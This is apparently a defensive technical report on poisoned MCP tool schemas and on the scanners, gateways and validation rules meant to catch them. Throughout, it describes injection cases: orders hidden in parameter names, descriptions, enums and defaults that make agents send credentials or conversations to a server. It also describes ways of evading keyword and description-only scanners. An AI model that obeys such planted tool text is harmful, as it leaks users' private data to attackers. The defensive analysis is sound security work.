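The most common parameter set among the `send_email` tools was `to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc` and `bcc`, but only 25 tools (14.8%) used it. Another 71 rare sets together covered 91 tools (53.8%), so at least 51 of those sets must each appear in only one tool. A scanner that flagged every `send_email` tool with a unique parameter set would therefore flag at least 30% of these tools.

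Many of the differences are probably trivial, since changing one name is enough to make a new set. But a scanner that only counted how often each set occurs couldn't distinguish a harmless renaming from an added parameter that collects data.

The records contain parameter names but no types, parameter descriptions, enums or defaults, so they can't show how often a legitimate tool has a whole sentence as a default, or an enum with no option for refusing. Without that baseline, nobody can say how suspicious either one is.

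The records come from an earlier study, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which also searched for attacks. Among suspicious tool descriptions in the mcp.so registry, it identified six cases of instructions that could influence a model. One told the model to finish its current task and then call another tool that marks an email as handled. This could be an attempt to hijack the agent or, equally, a developer's clumsy description of a workflow. The search covered tool descriptions, so it did not count attacks in schemas.

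### Orders in honest schemas

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, looked at the text itself. They chose 100 MCP servers from GitHub, starting with the most popular, connected to each one and collected the definitions of 1,856 tools. They then sorted the descriptions into four levels by how much guidance each contained:

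| What the text contains | Tool descriptions | Parameter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or nothing informative | 0.05% | 9.70% |
| Only the basic function | 65.19% | 11.26% |
| Operational constraints, such as input requirements | 27.75% | 77.21% |
| Explicit security limits or warnings against misuse | 7.00% | 1.83% |

Tool descriptions mostly state what a tool does, while parameter descriptions mostly state what a value has to look like. Each column adds up to 1,856 entries, one per tool, so the researchers apparently pooled each tool's parameter descriptions into one entry. If so, 77% is the share of tools with a constraint somewhere in their parameter descriptions, and the share of individual parameters with one could be much lower. The sample also favours popular projects and leaves out servers that generate their tool definitions while running.

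A developer writing a harmless description can easily phrase a constraint as an order, for example that a date must be in a certain format or that the caller should always include a country code. Shi and colleagues didn't count words like "must" and "always", but if most tools state constraints, these words are probably common in harmless schemas.

How much a word tells a scanner depends on how much more often it occurs in poisoned schemas than in honest ones. By Bayes' rule,

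odds of poisoning after seeing the word = odds before × P(word | poisoned) / P(word | honest)

As a made-up example, suppose "must" or "always" appeared in 90% of poisoned schemas and 60% of legitimate ones. Finding either word would multiply the odds that a schema is poisoned by only 1.5, so if one schema in 1,000 is poisoned, the chance would rise to about 1.5 in 1,000. A phrase found in 50% of poisoned schemas and 0.1% of legitimate ones would multiply the odds by 500, but an attacker who knew that a scanner looked for that phrase could reword it.

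The content of an instruction is better evidence of an attack than its presence. "Must be between 0 and 100" restricts the value of the parameter it describes. An attack usually also requires the model to do something else, such as use another tool, or to supply information that the task doesn't need.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that flags tool descriptions if they contain an imperative verb followed by a tool name or web address, contain encoded text, or exceed 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. Six of those nine descriptions named another tool for a good reason, such as to recommend a different file-reading tool from the same server.

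Poisoned tools are presumably much rarer than harmless ones, so with a false alarm rate of 7.2%, most alarms could be false. If one tool in 1,000 were poisoned and the scanner caught 44% of poisoned tools, it would raise about 160 false alarms for every poisoned tool it detected. The test covered only tool descriptions, so the false alarm rate for schema text could be higher or lower.

The most careful suppliers may get the most false alarms. In Shi and colleagues' survey, tool descriptions with explicit security warnings averaged 264 tokens, or about 1,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. That is twice the limit in Shaikh and Montaruli's length check. Such warnings also tend to mention passwords, private files or dangerous commands, which a scanner might associate with theft.

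Shi and colleagues use instructions in tool descriptions as a defence. Their system, SpellSmith, is designed to protect honest servers whose faulty code an attacker could exploit by getting the model to send a dangerous argument. It rewrites the tool description to explain the risk, list the kinds of request the model should reject and set out checks to make before a call. In tests with GPT-4o, the rewritten descriptions cut the attack success rate from 56.6% to 6.7%. A scanner that treated all behavioural instructions in a description as poisoning would reject these descriptions too.

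### Snyk Agent Scan

Snyk Agent Scan is the successor to MCP-Scan, which Invariant Labs developed. It finds the agents and MCP servers on a user's computer, retrieves the tool definitions, runs some checks locally and sends data to Snyk's service for the remaining checks. Snyk says this data includes tool names and descriptions, and repeats the statement for version 0.5.0.

Snyk doesn't mention the input schema in the statement. "Descriptions" could mean only tool descriptions or also include parameter descriptions. Snyk also wrote the statement to tell users what data leaves their computer, so it may not be a complete list of what the scanner reads.

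Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, an undated list of the problems MCP-Scan can report, suggests that the scanner looks for poisoning in tool descriptions. It defines all three of its tool-poisoning issues by what the tool description contains. One of them covers any instruction that interferes with the agent's course of action. The scanner gives a milder warning if a description contains a single suspicious word such as "important", and another if the description has changed. The list also covers skills (packages of written instructions for agents), which the scanner has supported since version 0.4, so at least part of the list was written after the scanner's first release.

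Published tests of MCP-Scan are older. In Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025), the scanner flagged a tool with a poisoned description. The tool's only parameter was an ordinary search term, so the demonstration didn't test whether the scanner detects instructions hidden in schemas. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) ran MCP-Scan on malicious servers, and the scanner detected only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers attributed this to the scanner's focus on descriptions and on the flow of information between tools.

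Both tests date from August or September 2025 and may not describe the current product. Part of the analysis runs on Snyk's servers, so Snyk could start reading more fields without releasing a new version of the program. A test would therefore need to record its date as well as the version number.

### Cisco's MCP Scanner

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* is further from a simple description check, at least in design. Version 4.6.0, documented on an undated page, has three main analysers: YARA pattern-matching rules, a language model acting as a judge, and Cisco's commercial inspection service. The scanner can also read a saved file of tool definitions, whose format includes the input schema. It therefore receives the parameter names, enums, defaults and nested objects, but its documentation doesn't specify which of them each analyser examines.

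In a blog post about the scanner, Cisco describes an analysis of each tool's "definition, description and implementation", which includes the schema if "definition" has its usual meaning. According to the documentation, another check reads tool descriptions, but it looks for missing safeguards rather than hidden instructions.

A test from September 2026 suggests that the fixed rules are easy to avoid. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner missed 615 of 731 sessions with a malicious server, or 84%. The scanner's rule for coercive instructions matched exact phrases in tool descriptions, and many of those phrases were apparently taken from published attacks. The researchers worded their instructions differently, so the rule didn't match them.

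The 84% does not measure how well the scanner reads schemas, however. Of the 82 malicious servers in the collection, 52 left the tool definitions unchanged and altered only what the server did, so no check of tool definitions could have caught them.

### A gateway that edits definitions

A gateway sits between the client and its servers, so it can change a tool definition before the model reads it. *Tool Metadata Controls* documents one such gateway, an adapter for MCP servers. The page has no date or version number, but it is unusually precise about fields.

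The adapter has two separate controls. The first, on by default, cleans text by removing invisible characters, standardising the rest and limiting its length. It applies to the titles and descriptions of the tool and its input and output schemas, and to the title in the annotations. It doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, so a plainly written instruction of moderate length would pass. The second, stricter control hides any tool whose text would have needed cleaning.

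The other control can shorten or delete descriptions, including those nested inside the schema. According to the adapter's documentation, it covers nested descriptions because a supplier could otherwise evade it by moving poisoned text from the tool description into a parameter description. Description-only scanning has the same weakness. The control keeps all descriptions by default because deleting them also removes information that people and models need.

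Even at its strictest, the control affects only descriptions. Parameter names, enum values, defaults and the required list still reach the client. An operator who deleted every description would still be exposed to Kosman's parameter-name attack.

### Scanners that skip the schema

The undated source code of Clawdstrike's *hunt-scan 0.2.5*, a smaller tool, contains two local checks. One looks for suspicious phrases and hidden characters in the tool description. The other compares the tool's name with those of well-known tools to detect malicious imitations. Neither check uses the input schema, although the program has a place to store it.

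The phrase check also skips any tool that has no description. An attacker could leave out the tool description, put an instruction in a parameter description and avoid the check entirely. The program can also send its records to a remote service for analysis, which may examine more than the local checks do.

*Exposed by Design* (August 2026) studied MCP servers on the public internet using a scanner called Corvus. Corvus compares tool descriptions with 47 known patterns of malicious instruction. It also calculates a hash of each schema, a short code that changes if the schema does, then requests the schema again about 30 seconds later or after a tool call and compares the two hashes. This can reveal a schema that changes during a session, but one poisoned from the start would have the same hash both times.

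The table shows what the documentation or code establishes about each program. "Unclear" means that the published material doesn't settle the question.

| Program | Version or date | Tool description | Parameter descriptions | Parameter names | Enums and defaults | Nested objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | 0.5.0, undated | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 4.6.0, undated | Yes | Unclear; receives them | Unclear; receives them | Unclear; receives them | Unclear; receives them |
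| Adapter in *Tool Metadata Controls* | No version, undated | Yes | Optional, off by default | No | No | Descriptions only, off by default |
| hunt-scan, local checks | 0.2.5, undated | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Corvus | August 2026 | Yes | Only for changes | Only for changes | Only for changes | Only for changes |

Description-only scanning therefore still exists, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the norm. Cisco's program at least receives the whole schema, and a language model acting as a judge could read all of it. Snyk's documentation is consistent with scanning either descriptions alone or the whole schema.

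The difference matters because much of a tool's text is in its schema. Shi and colleagues found that a tool's description averaged 55 tokens, while its parameter descriptions averaged 100. A scanner that reads only tool descriptions would cover about 36% of the descriptive text, before counting names, enums and defaults.

### Two poisoned schemas and a keyword filter

A scanner can read a schema and still miss a hidden instruction if it looks for the wrong thing. In July 2026, Rashidi ran two poisoned schemas through a simple keyword filter, which flagged neither. The filter flags a text only if it contains at least one expression from a list of commands and at least one from a list of sensitive subjects, such as passwords.

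In one schema, the attack was in a parameter description. The tool was presented as a check of the user's session, but the description contained a request for the whole conversation, including any credentials in it. The other schema was for a tool that runs software tests. Its default was a set of options that turned off security protections, and the enum listed the same options. An agent that accepted the default would have disabled the protections without reading any instruction to do so.

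Rashidi says this is because both texts read as configuration rather than commands. That explanation fits the default, which is only a value, but fits the parameter description less well, because the description begins with an order to supply the conversation. The filter missed that order because its verb wasn't on the list, so a longer list could have caught it.

Rashidi also reports that both texts matched the list of sensitive subjects and passed the filter only because they contained no listed command. But no entry in the published list matches the options in the default, so that text seems to have matched neither half of the filter. If so, catching the two texts would require different changes to the filter. Dropping the requirement for a command would catch the parameter description but not the default, and it would also flag legitimate tools that request an access token.

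To check for false alarms, Rashidi ran the filter on 25 harmless tool descriptions, and it flagged none. With so few examples, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Rashidi wrote the descriptions for the test instead of collecting them from real servers, and they didn't include parameter descriptions or defaults, so the filter's false alarm rate on real schemas is unknown.

Rashidi also built both the filter and the attacks, so the test shows that such a filter can fail, but not how often commercial scanners do. Rashidi calls the filter representative of those in use but doesn't compare it with a named product. A scanner that uses a language model as a judge might well have flagged a request for credentials.

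The test also ran without a model. Rashidi's own program called the session tool with a made-up credential, and the credential appeared in the server's log. This shows only that the server would receive whatever an agent entered.

Both texts also used ordinary, readable characters, so Rashidi counted them as visible to a human reviewer. This assumes that the client displays the full schema and that somebody reads it, but Rashidi says mainstream clients show tool names and only sometimes descriptions.

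### Three causes of a miss

A scanner can miss a poisoned schema because it never reads the poisoned field, because it checks the field only for certain phrases, or because it analyzes the text's meaning and classifies it as legitimate. The results above include clear cases of the first two, and the causes need different fixes.

Suppose the adding tool has a required parameter named `user_city`, with the description "The user's current city". The local checks in hunt-scan would read only the tool's name and "Add two numbers". Extending those checks to the schema would be easy, since the program already has the data.

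A keyword filter that received the parameter description would find no command or mention of a password. Adding phrases to its list wouldn't help much, because the text contains nothing unusual. Cisco's rules had the same limitation in September 2026, when the attacks did contain orders but worded them differently. A language model would work better than a list of phrases on those attacks, because it could recognise many of the rewordings.

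Even a language model that understood `user_city` perfectly might approve it. The parameter would be normal and necessary on a weather tool. It has no obvious purpose on the adding tool, but the supplier could invent one, for example by claiming that rounding rules vary by country. The tools for sending email have 78 different sets of parameters among them, so a judge that rejected every unfamiliar parameter would reject many legitimate tools. The text alone may not contain enough information to tell malicious parameters from legitimate ones.

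Enums can cause the same difficulty. A list of storage periods with no option to refuse is suspicious on a tool that adds numbers, but a backup service might offer the same list because its purpose is to store data.

A buyer or researcher could find out which cause applies to a particular scanner without its source code. They would take a sentence that the scanner reliably flags in a tool description and move it unchanged into a parameter description, a parameter name, an enum value, a default and a nested object. If the scanner misses it in one of these places, it probably doesn't read that field or doesn't apply the same check there. They would then reword the sentence in a field that the scanner does read. If the scanner misses the new wording, it probably depends on particular phrases. If it flags the new wording but accepts an unnecessary request for personal data, it can interpret the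 text but can't determine whether the tool needs the data.

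## What full-schema validation would have to check

A checker that reads the whole schema still needs rules for what to reject. Some rules cover the form of each field, and ordinary code can apply them. Others cover whether the tool needs the data its parameters collect, which takes judgement. A third set requires comparing the definition with the version the user approved. The checker has to apply all of these rules before the model reads the definition, because a poisoned definition can influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool.

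Nobody appears to have tested such a check as a whole. Kosman recommends that clients allow only schema structures and parameters that someone has vetted, and reject or flag everything else. A company with a dozen approved tools could do that, but a client that lets its users connect to any server would encounter too many schemas to vet. Tools for sending email alone have dozens of different parameter sets. Such a client needs rules that work on schemas nobody has seen before.

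### Rules about form

| Rule | What it stops | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| The schema must be valid under the edition of JSON Schema it declares | Text in `type` | Tools with badly written schemas |
| Only known keywords may appear | Text in an invented key | Tools that use a vendor's own keywords |
| Each name in a required list must belong to a declared parameter | Text in the required list; parameters that a reader of the schema would not find | Tools that rely on undeclared arguments |
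| Parameter names and enum values must be short and use ordinary characters | Whole sentences in either place | Tools with unusual names or long options |
| A default must satisfy the parameter's own schema | A sentence as the default for a number | Tools with careless defaults |
| No text may contain invisible characters | Instructions that a reviewer can't see | Some text in languages such as Persian |

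MCP already requires valid schemas, but a client shouldn't assume that its library enforces MCP's rules. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript development kits with the November 2025 version of the specification. They confirmed that the Python kit failed to enforce 13 rules and the TypeScript kit 19, most of them about formats such as web addresses, although both kits had passed MCP's official test suite. They also sent two malformed web addresses to each of 32 public servers, and all 32 accepted both. These failures involved MCP's own messages, not tools' input schemas, but a client built on either kit should still run a separate validator on every schema.

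The keyword rule is harder to apply because legitimate suppliers also use extra keys. MCP's `x-mcp-header` shows how a client can permit a key without permitting free text. Model Context Protocol requires its value to contain no spaces and be unique within the schema, and allows it only on a string, integer or boolean parameter. A client that connects over HTTP must leave out any tool that breaks these rules, but it keeps the server's other tools. A client could handle each vendor keyword it supports in the same way.

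For all other unknown keys, deleting the key is better than rejecting the tool. A validator ignores keywords it doesn't know, so deletion normally leaves the set of valid calls unchanged. But if a reference in the schema points inside the key, deleting the key would break the reference, so the client should reject the schema. Deletion also removes any legitimate guidance in the key, but some prompt formats, such as the gpt-oss template, discard it anyway.

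A client also has to decide how to handle unlisted fields outside the schema. Shi and colleagues found a field named `execution` in 17% of the tools they surveyed. The July 2026 specification doesn't list this field, so the servers were probably following an earlier version. A client that rejected every tool with an unlisted field would lose about one in six of the surveyed tools.

The keyword rule doesn't remove every hiding place, because some known keywords can contain free text. `format` accepts any string, and `pattern`, which is meant for text-matching rules, accepts most sentences. The standard allows a client to delete `$comment`, but the client has to pass the other text on to the checks for meaning.

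Applying MCP's recommended limits for tool names to parameter names would block ordinary sentences, because the limits don't allow spaces. It would also block some legitimate names, such as the ones ending in brackets that Li and colleagues found when they tested commercial data services. A client could let a trusted supplier use such names, or show the model plain names and restore the originals in the call.

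The rules for enum values have to be looser, since a list of departments may well include "Human Resources". A maximum length would keep out long instructions and leave most lists intact. A client shouldn't discourage enums altogether, because Li and colleagues found that enums prevented nearly all wrong values in calls to honest services.

A rule requiring every parameter to have an enum, a pattern, a format or a numeric limit would reject most of the parameters that Li and colleagues examined in public descriptions of web services. Of those 721,320 parameters, only 15.2% had any of these constraints. The share may differ for MCP tools, but a search tool clearly needs a parameter that accepts any text.

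Defaults often break the rules by accident. A Python programmer who declares a text parameter with the default `None` can end up with a schema whose type is `string` and whose default is `null`. Here too, the client can delete the default and keep the tool. Validators don't use defaults, so deleting one doesn't change which calls are valid.

One of Rashidi's eight attacks directly supports the rule on invisible characters. Four of the eight passed a keyword filter, but only this one also stayed hidden from a human reviewer. It used characters that mainstream terminals, chat programs and code editors don't display but the model still receives. A total ban would damage some legitimate text, because Persian and Hindi use certain invisible characters to control how letters join. A client could allow those few and reject the rest.

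### Walking the schema

A schema can contain other schemas, so the check has to visit all of them. In the pseudocode below, the client has already validated the schema and refused any reference to another document.

```python
def walk(schema, outer_names, depth):
    if schema is True or schema is False:
        return                       # valid schemas with no fields
    if already_visited(schema, outer_names):
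        return                       # a schema may refer to itself
    if depth > MAX_DEPTH or too_many_schemas():
        reject("too large to check")

    for key in schema:
        if key not in KNOWN_KEYWORDS:
            delete_or_reject(key)

    names = outer_names | declared_names(schema)
    for name in property_names(schema):
        check_name(name)
    for name in required_names(schema):
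        if name not in names:
            reject(name)
    for value in enum_values(schema):        # includes const
        check_value(value)
    if "default" in schema:
        if not valid(schema["default"], schema):
            delete_or_reject("default")
    save_text_for_review(schema)

    for part in same_object_parts(schema):   # alternatives, references
        walk(part, names, depth + 1)
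    for child in child_schemas(schema):      # parameters, array items
        walk(child, set(), depth + 1)
```

The last two loops differ because some nested schemas describe the same object as their parent. Suppose a tool looks up a customer by email address or phone number. Its schema might declare both parameters at the top and then use `anyOf`, a keyword for alternatives, with one branch that requires `email` and another that requires `phone`. Neither branch declares any parameters. A walk that looked for declarations only inside each branch would reject this legitimate tool, so the walk carries the parent's parameter names into each branch. It starts with an empty set when it moves into a nested object or an array item, because the parent's parameters don't exist there.

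The function `declared_names` also has to search alternatives and references, since a schema may declare a parameter in one part and require it in another. `required_names` has to include names from `dependentRequired` as well as `required`.

A schema can keep reusable parts under `$defs`, and the walk reaches those parts only through the references that use them. The client should delete any part that no reference uses, because the walk would miss it but a prompt format that prints the raw schema would still show it to the model. Model Context Protocol forbids clients from automatically fetching references over the network and recommends rejecting schemas that fail to validate because of such a reference. If clients did fetch them, a supplier could keep part of the schema on a website and change it after the check.

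The specification also recommends limits on a schema's depth, its number of subschemas or the time spent validating it. The pseudocode rejects a tool whose schema exceeds a limit, because if the client stopped checking there and accepted the rest, an attacker could put an instruction just beyond the limit.

The saved text should keep each description with the parts of the schema around it. Li and colleagues note that suppliers describe a list-valued parameter at the level of the array, while the type and enum are in the schema for its items, one level down. A program that examined each level separately would process the permitted values without the description that explains them. For the same reason, a reviewer should see the path to each piece of text, the parameter's type and whether the parameter is required.

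### Kosman's four cases

The form rules would catch three of the four definitions that Kosman tried in Cursor:

| Where Kosman put the instruction | Rule that applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Type of a parameter | Valid schema | Tool rejected |
| Required list | Required names must belong to declared parameters | Tool rejected |
| Invented key | Known keywords only | Key deleted or tool rejected |
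| Parameter name | None | Tool accepted |

For the required list, this is a real improvement on what Cursor did in 2025, because the model would never see the instruction.

The parameter name passes validation because it looks like any other. It has 31 characters, all letters or underscores, and the schema declares it as a string. A 30-character limit would block it, but Pearcy obtained the conversation with a name of only 20 characters, and many legitimate names are longer than that.

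The protection is also weaker than three out of four, because an attacker who can no longer use an invented key can move the same words to a parameter description, which the form rules don't restrict. Both of Rashidi's poisoned schemas would probably pass too, one because its instruction was in a parameter description and the other because its enum allowed the dangerous default. The form rules help by limiting the instructions to a few places where a reviewer can find them.

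### Whether the tool needs what it asks for

To check meaning, a person or a second model has to compare each parameter with the tool's stated purpose. Useful questions include:

- What would a truthful value contain, and where would the model get it?
- Would the tool work any worse without it?
- If there is an enum, does it include a value for refusing or for not knowing?
- What does the default agree to or switch off?
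- Does the text ask for anything other than a value for this parameter?

In the adding tool, `rounding` raises no concerns. A parameter for the user's city would raise one, because the sum is the same without it. Kosman's parameter would too, because its truthful value is a private login key. The storage enum fails the third question because it offers no way to refuse, and Rashidi's default fails the fourth because it turned off security protections. These checks don't depend on finding words such as "must", which are probably common in harmless schemas.

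Some legitimate tools need information from earlier in the conversation. In the shop example, both tools that use `basket_id` belong to the same server, so the server receives only what it sent. A reviewer could therefore accept parameters for data that the server supplied or that the user gave for the task, and ask for a reason when the data would come from elsewhere. The client can check part of this during a call by confirming that an identifier such as `basket_id` exactly matches a string in one of that server's earlier results.

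Other tools do need broad context. A tool that summarises a conversation has to receive the conversation. Reading the schema can't show whether the tool's supplier will misuse that data, so the user has to decide whether to trust the supplier with it.

A poisoned definition can also mislead a second model, since that model reads the same text as the agent. The client can limit the damage by giving the second model no tools, no private data and only the task of answering the questions above. Then the worst outcome is a wrong approval. Before showing the model the schema, the client could also give it the tool's name and a one-line summary and ask it to list the parameters it would expect. The attacker would still control the summary, but could not use the parameter descriptions to influence that list. No published test shows how much either measure would help against poisoned schemas.

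Checking every field also produces more false alarms. The servers that Shi and colleagues surveyed had about 19 tools each. Suppose each tool has five parameters, or about 95 per server, and the second model wrongly flags 1% of harmless parameters. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless server is 1 − 0.99⁹⁵, or about 62%. So a client probably shouldn't block a tool because of one doubtful flag. It could ask the user about that parameter, or leave it out of calls if it is optional.

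A person would be harder to fool with a direct order, but would have a lot to read. Based on the average lengths Shi and colleagues measured, a server's descriptions total nearly 2,900 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words, not counting names, enums and defaults. Most users won't read that much before using a simple tool, such as one that adds two numbers. Human review is more realistic in a company where one person checks a server for everybody else. For that to work, the reviewer has to see exactly what the model will receive. Rashidi argues that approval windows should reproduce the definition byte for byte, and criticises MCP for not requiring it.

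### Detecting a change

A definition that passed every check on Monday may be different on Tuesday. To detect this, the client can store a hash of the definition. The procedure has four steps:

1. The client takes the JSON as it arrived and rejects it if any object contains the same key twice, because different programs may then read different values.
2. It puts the definition into a canonical form, which means sorting the keys of each object and removing the spacing between elements. It leaves the text and the order of lists unchanged.
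3. It computes the hash and, once the user approves the tool, stores it.
4. Whenever it fetches the definition again, it repeats the first two steps and compares hashes. If they differ, it withholds the tool from the model until the user approves the new version.

The canonical form prevents false alarms from a server that sends the same keys in a different order. It shouldn't normalize the text, because a definition with an added invisible character would then have the same hash as the original. Lists keep their order because the order of options can influence a model, even though it doesn't affect validation.

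The hash has to cover the whole definition. If the supplier of the adding tool changed the default for `rounding` from `none` to `whole`, the description would still be "Add two numbers", and a hash of the description alone would not change. The client also has to compute the hash before a library alters the JSON. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the development kit filled in a missing field, so the result looked the same as a message that had included it.

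The client can't rely on the server to announce changes, because a malicious server can withhold the notice. Rashidi adds that MCP's change notification is meant to tell clients their copy is out of date, and that the protocol doesn't require them to ask the user again. None of Rashidi's eight attacks triggered a new approval, including one that changed the definition after the user had accepted it. A client should also store each hash under the server's address, not the server's self-reported name, which MCP's guidance says clients should not rely on for security.

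The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes the same weakness in deployed systems. A server that users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval. The guidance cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation, then replaced it after its second use to access the user's WhatsApp messages.

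Frequent updates are the main problem. A user who has to approve new versions every week may stop reading them, so the client should show only what has changed. Automatically approving changes that look restrictive would be risky. For example, removing an option from an enum makes a schema stricter, but that option might be the one that lets the user refuse.

A hash also says nothing about the first version. If the definition was poisoned when the user approved it, every later comparison will succeed.

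### Serving a trusted copy

A gateway can keep changes to a server's tool definitions from reaching the model by serving a stored copy instead. MuleSoft's *MCP Schema Validation Policy* documents this option in a commercial gateway. The operator stores an approved set of definitions, and the gateway uses it to answer clients' requests for the tool list without contacting the server. The gateway also validates each call's arguments against the stored schema.

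This stops a later change to any field from reaching the model, and the user doesn't have to approve anything. But if a legitimate server renames a parameter, the agent will keep using the old name, and calls may fail until the operator updates the copy. The method also depends on a careful first review, since the gateway would still serve the copy if it was poisoned from the start.

MuleSoft offers a weaker mode that passes on the server's list but compares it with the stored set. The comparison covers each tool's name, description, input schema, output schema and annotations, so it would detect a changed default or enum. The operator can record a difference, remove the affected tool or block the whole list. The mode can also flag a tool whose name differs by only a few letters from an approved one. MuleSoft rates change detection as its most reliable test and the search for suspicious text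 as its least reliable, with the most false alarms.

All these comparisons are off by default. The gateway also examines only the first 200 tools in a list unless the operator changes the limit, and it lets the rest through with a note in the log. An attacker who controlled a server could therefore put a poisoned tool after 200 harmless ones. Blocking the unexamined tools would be safer.

### Signed definitions

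A supplier can digitally sign a tool's definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered it since. *ETDI* (2025) proposes combining such signatures with OAuth, a common standard for granting programs limited access, to guard against rug pulls and impostors in MCP. In one example, an attacker copies the description and schema of a genuine document scanner and claims to be the same company. The user and the model can't tell the two tools apart by their definitions, but the impostor can't produce the company's signature. A blog post, *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, proposes a similar scheme in which the client verifies a standard form of the definition when it loads a tool.

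The signature identifies who wrote a definition but doesn't show that the contents are safe. Here the attacker is assumed to be the supplier, who can sign a poisoned definition. Rashidi makes the same objection to *ETDI*: a properly registered tool can still contain text that a reviewer doesn't see. The supplier could also sign a new version every day, so the client would have to tie the user's approval to one version rather than to the supplier's key.

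A signature is more useful if it comes from an independent reviewer who has read the whole schema. It then serves much the same purpose as a trusted copy, but any client can check it without a gateway. As with a hash, the reviewer and the client would have to use the same canonical form.

### Blocking unused parameters

Pearcy recommends that clients refuse to run a tool if it has a parameter that its code never uses. This check would have caught the simplest version of his attack. It would also have caught Kosman's parameter name, which the form rules miss.

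The client needs the server's code to apply the rule. A server that runs on the user's own computer may provide it, but a remote server sends only its definitions and results. Its operator could publish harmless source code and run different code. The NSA advises organisations to audit the code of MCP servers and to run them locally where possible. The rule would fit into such an audit.

An attacker who expects the rule can easily satisfy it, for instance by having the function measure the length of the text. Pearcy's data-stealing version sent the extra parameters to an outside address, so the code did use them. The test would have to determine whether a parameter affects the result the user wants, which is harder to automate.

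A client could test a remote server by comparing its results, for example by adding 2 and 4 with two different cities and checking whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues used a similar comparison to find out when commercial services silently ignored a search filter. They had to allow for noise, because repeating the same query could return slightly different counts. The method suits only tools that look things up, since testing a parameter of an email tool would mean sending two emails. A malicious server could also vary its answers to make the city seem relevant.

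Pearcy's rule would also block some tools from honest suppliers. A supplier might add a reasoning field like the one in Lin's experiment to improve the other arguments, then discard what the model writes there. The field counts as unused under the rule, and it sends the model's reasoning to the server, so a client would have reason to ask the user about it.

### Limiting what a tool can receive

All the measures so far try to keep poisoned definitions away from the model. A client can also assume that some will get through and restrict what each call sends. Lee and colleagues tested this against their WebMCP attacks in June 2026, using software that intercepted each call to a third-party tool and limited which argument fields the tool could receive.

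| Attack | Success without the limit | Success with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order in the tool description | 59% | 0% |
| Order in a very long tool description | 36% | 0% |
| Order in the tool description plus the read-only hint | 61% | 0% |

The agents still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, so the limit worked without making the models harder to mislead. It should also work against poisoned schemas, because it acts on the arguments regardless of which field contains the malicious instructions, but this is an inference, since all three attacks used the tool description.

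The zeros show little about how hard it is to choose the right limit. Lee and colleagues don't list the fields they allowed, and a supplier can't learn anything from the arguments if its tool isn't allowed to receive any. They report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before, but none of the tasks needed the third-party tool. A legitimate translation service would have to receive the text, so a strict limit would make it useless. Lee and colleagues also ran the defence in a simulated layer outside the browser, and they acknowledge that its practical overhead is still unknown.

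The right limit is easy to choose for the adding tool. The client could allow two numbers and a rounding option and drop everything else, including a city the schema requires. The server might then reject the call, which would at least show the user that the tool requires unrelated data. For tools that handle text, the client could allow what the user typed for the task and ask before sending anything from a private file or another server's results.

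A limit on outside tools doesn't cover attacks that work through trusted tools, such as the one in Invariant Labs' email experiment. To stop that attack, the client would have to compare the email's recipient with the user's request. A limit on data wouldn't help much with the storage enum either, because the harm there comes from what the agent agrees to.

The NSA recommends a related control at the edge of an organisation's network, either a filter that allows connections only to approved addresses or software that looks for confidential data in outgoing traffic. An address filter would stop a tool on the user's computer from sending data to an unapproved address. It wouldn't stop a call to a remote MCP server that the organisation has approved, so the filter has to examine the contents of those calls.

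### What MCP and OWASP require

The July 2026 specification covers only part of such a check:

| Check | Status in MCP's rules for tools and schemas |
|---|---|
| Schema is valid under the edition it declares | Required |
| Client doesn't fetch network references automatically | Required |
| Tool with an invalid `x-mcp-header` is left out | Required over HTTP |
| Limits on the size of a schema or the time to validate it | Recommended |
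| Limits on the length and characters of tool names | Recommended |
| Limits on parameter names and enum values | No rule |
| Unknown keywords | No rule |
| Required names belong to declared parameters | No rule |
| Defaults satisfy their own schema | No rule |
| Parameters fit the tool's purpose | No rule |
| New approval after a change | No rule |

A client that followed only the specification's binding rules would reject the poisoned type and accept Kosman's other three cases. The specification warns about untrusted annotations but not about untrusted descriptions, names or defaults. It also advises showing the user each call's arguments, which could help a careful user notice a stolen key if the approval window displays the full value.

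OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, includes tool poisoning in its top ten MCP risks, a list that is still a trial version. The list defines tool poisoning broadly as compromising the tools, plugins or outputs that a model depends on, and the definition sets no rules for individual fields. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* calls for strict validation.

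Other organisations' summaries of the guide suggest that this mostly means checking data against a schema. According to Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, OWASP wants a JSON Schema for every tool's inputs and outputs, and limits on the size of all data. These rules protect a legitimate server from bad arguments. If the schema itself is poisoned, a server can follow them all and still collect the user's data.

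The guide's advice on signatures comes closer to full-schema validation. Cyber Compliance Watch reports that the guide requires signed tool manifests as a defence against rug pulls and tool poisoning. Under the *MCP Security Checklist*, the software company FlowHunt's account of OWASP's minimum requirements, an authorised approver signs each tool's description, schema, version and permissions, so changing an enum or default would invalidate the signature. The server verifies the signature when it loads the tool, which helps an honest operator whose tools someone has tampered with. But a malicious operator can skip this check, so the client or a gateway has to verify the signature to protect the user.

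Advice based on the OWASP list can be narrower. Microsoft's *MCP03*, which covers tool poisoning, says production systems should allow only tools from an approved registry, and any change to a tool's description or behaviour should trigger a review. An organisation that followed this literally could miss a new required parameter if the tool's description and results stayed the same.
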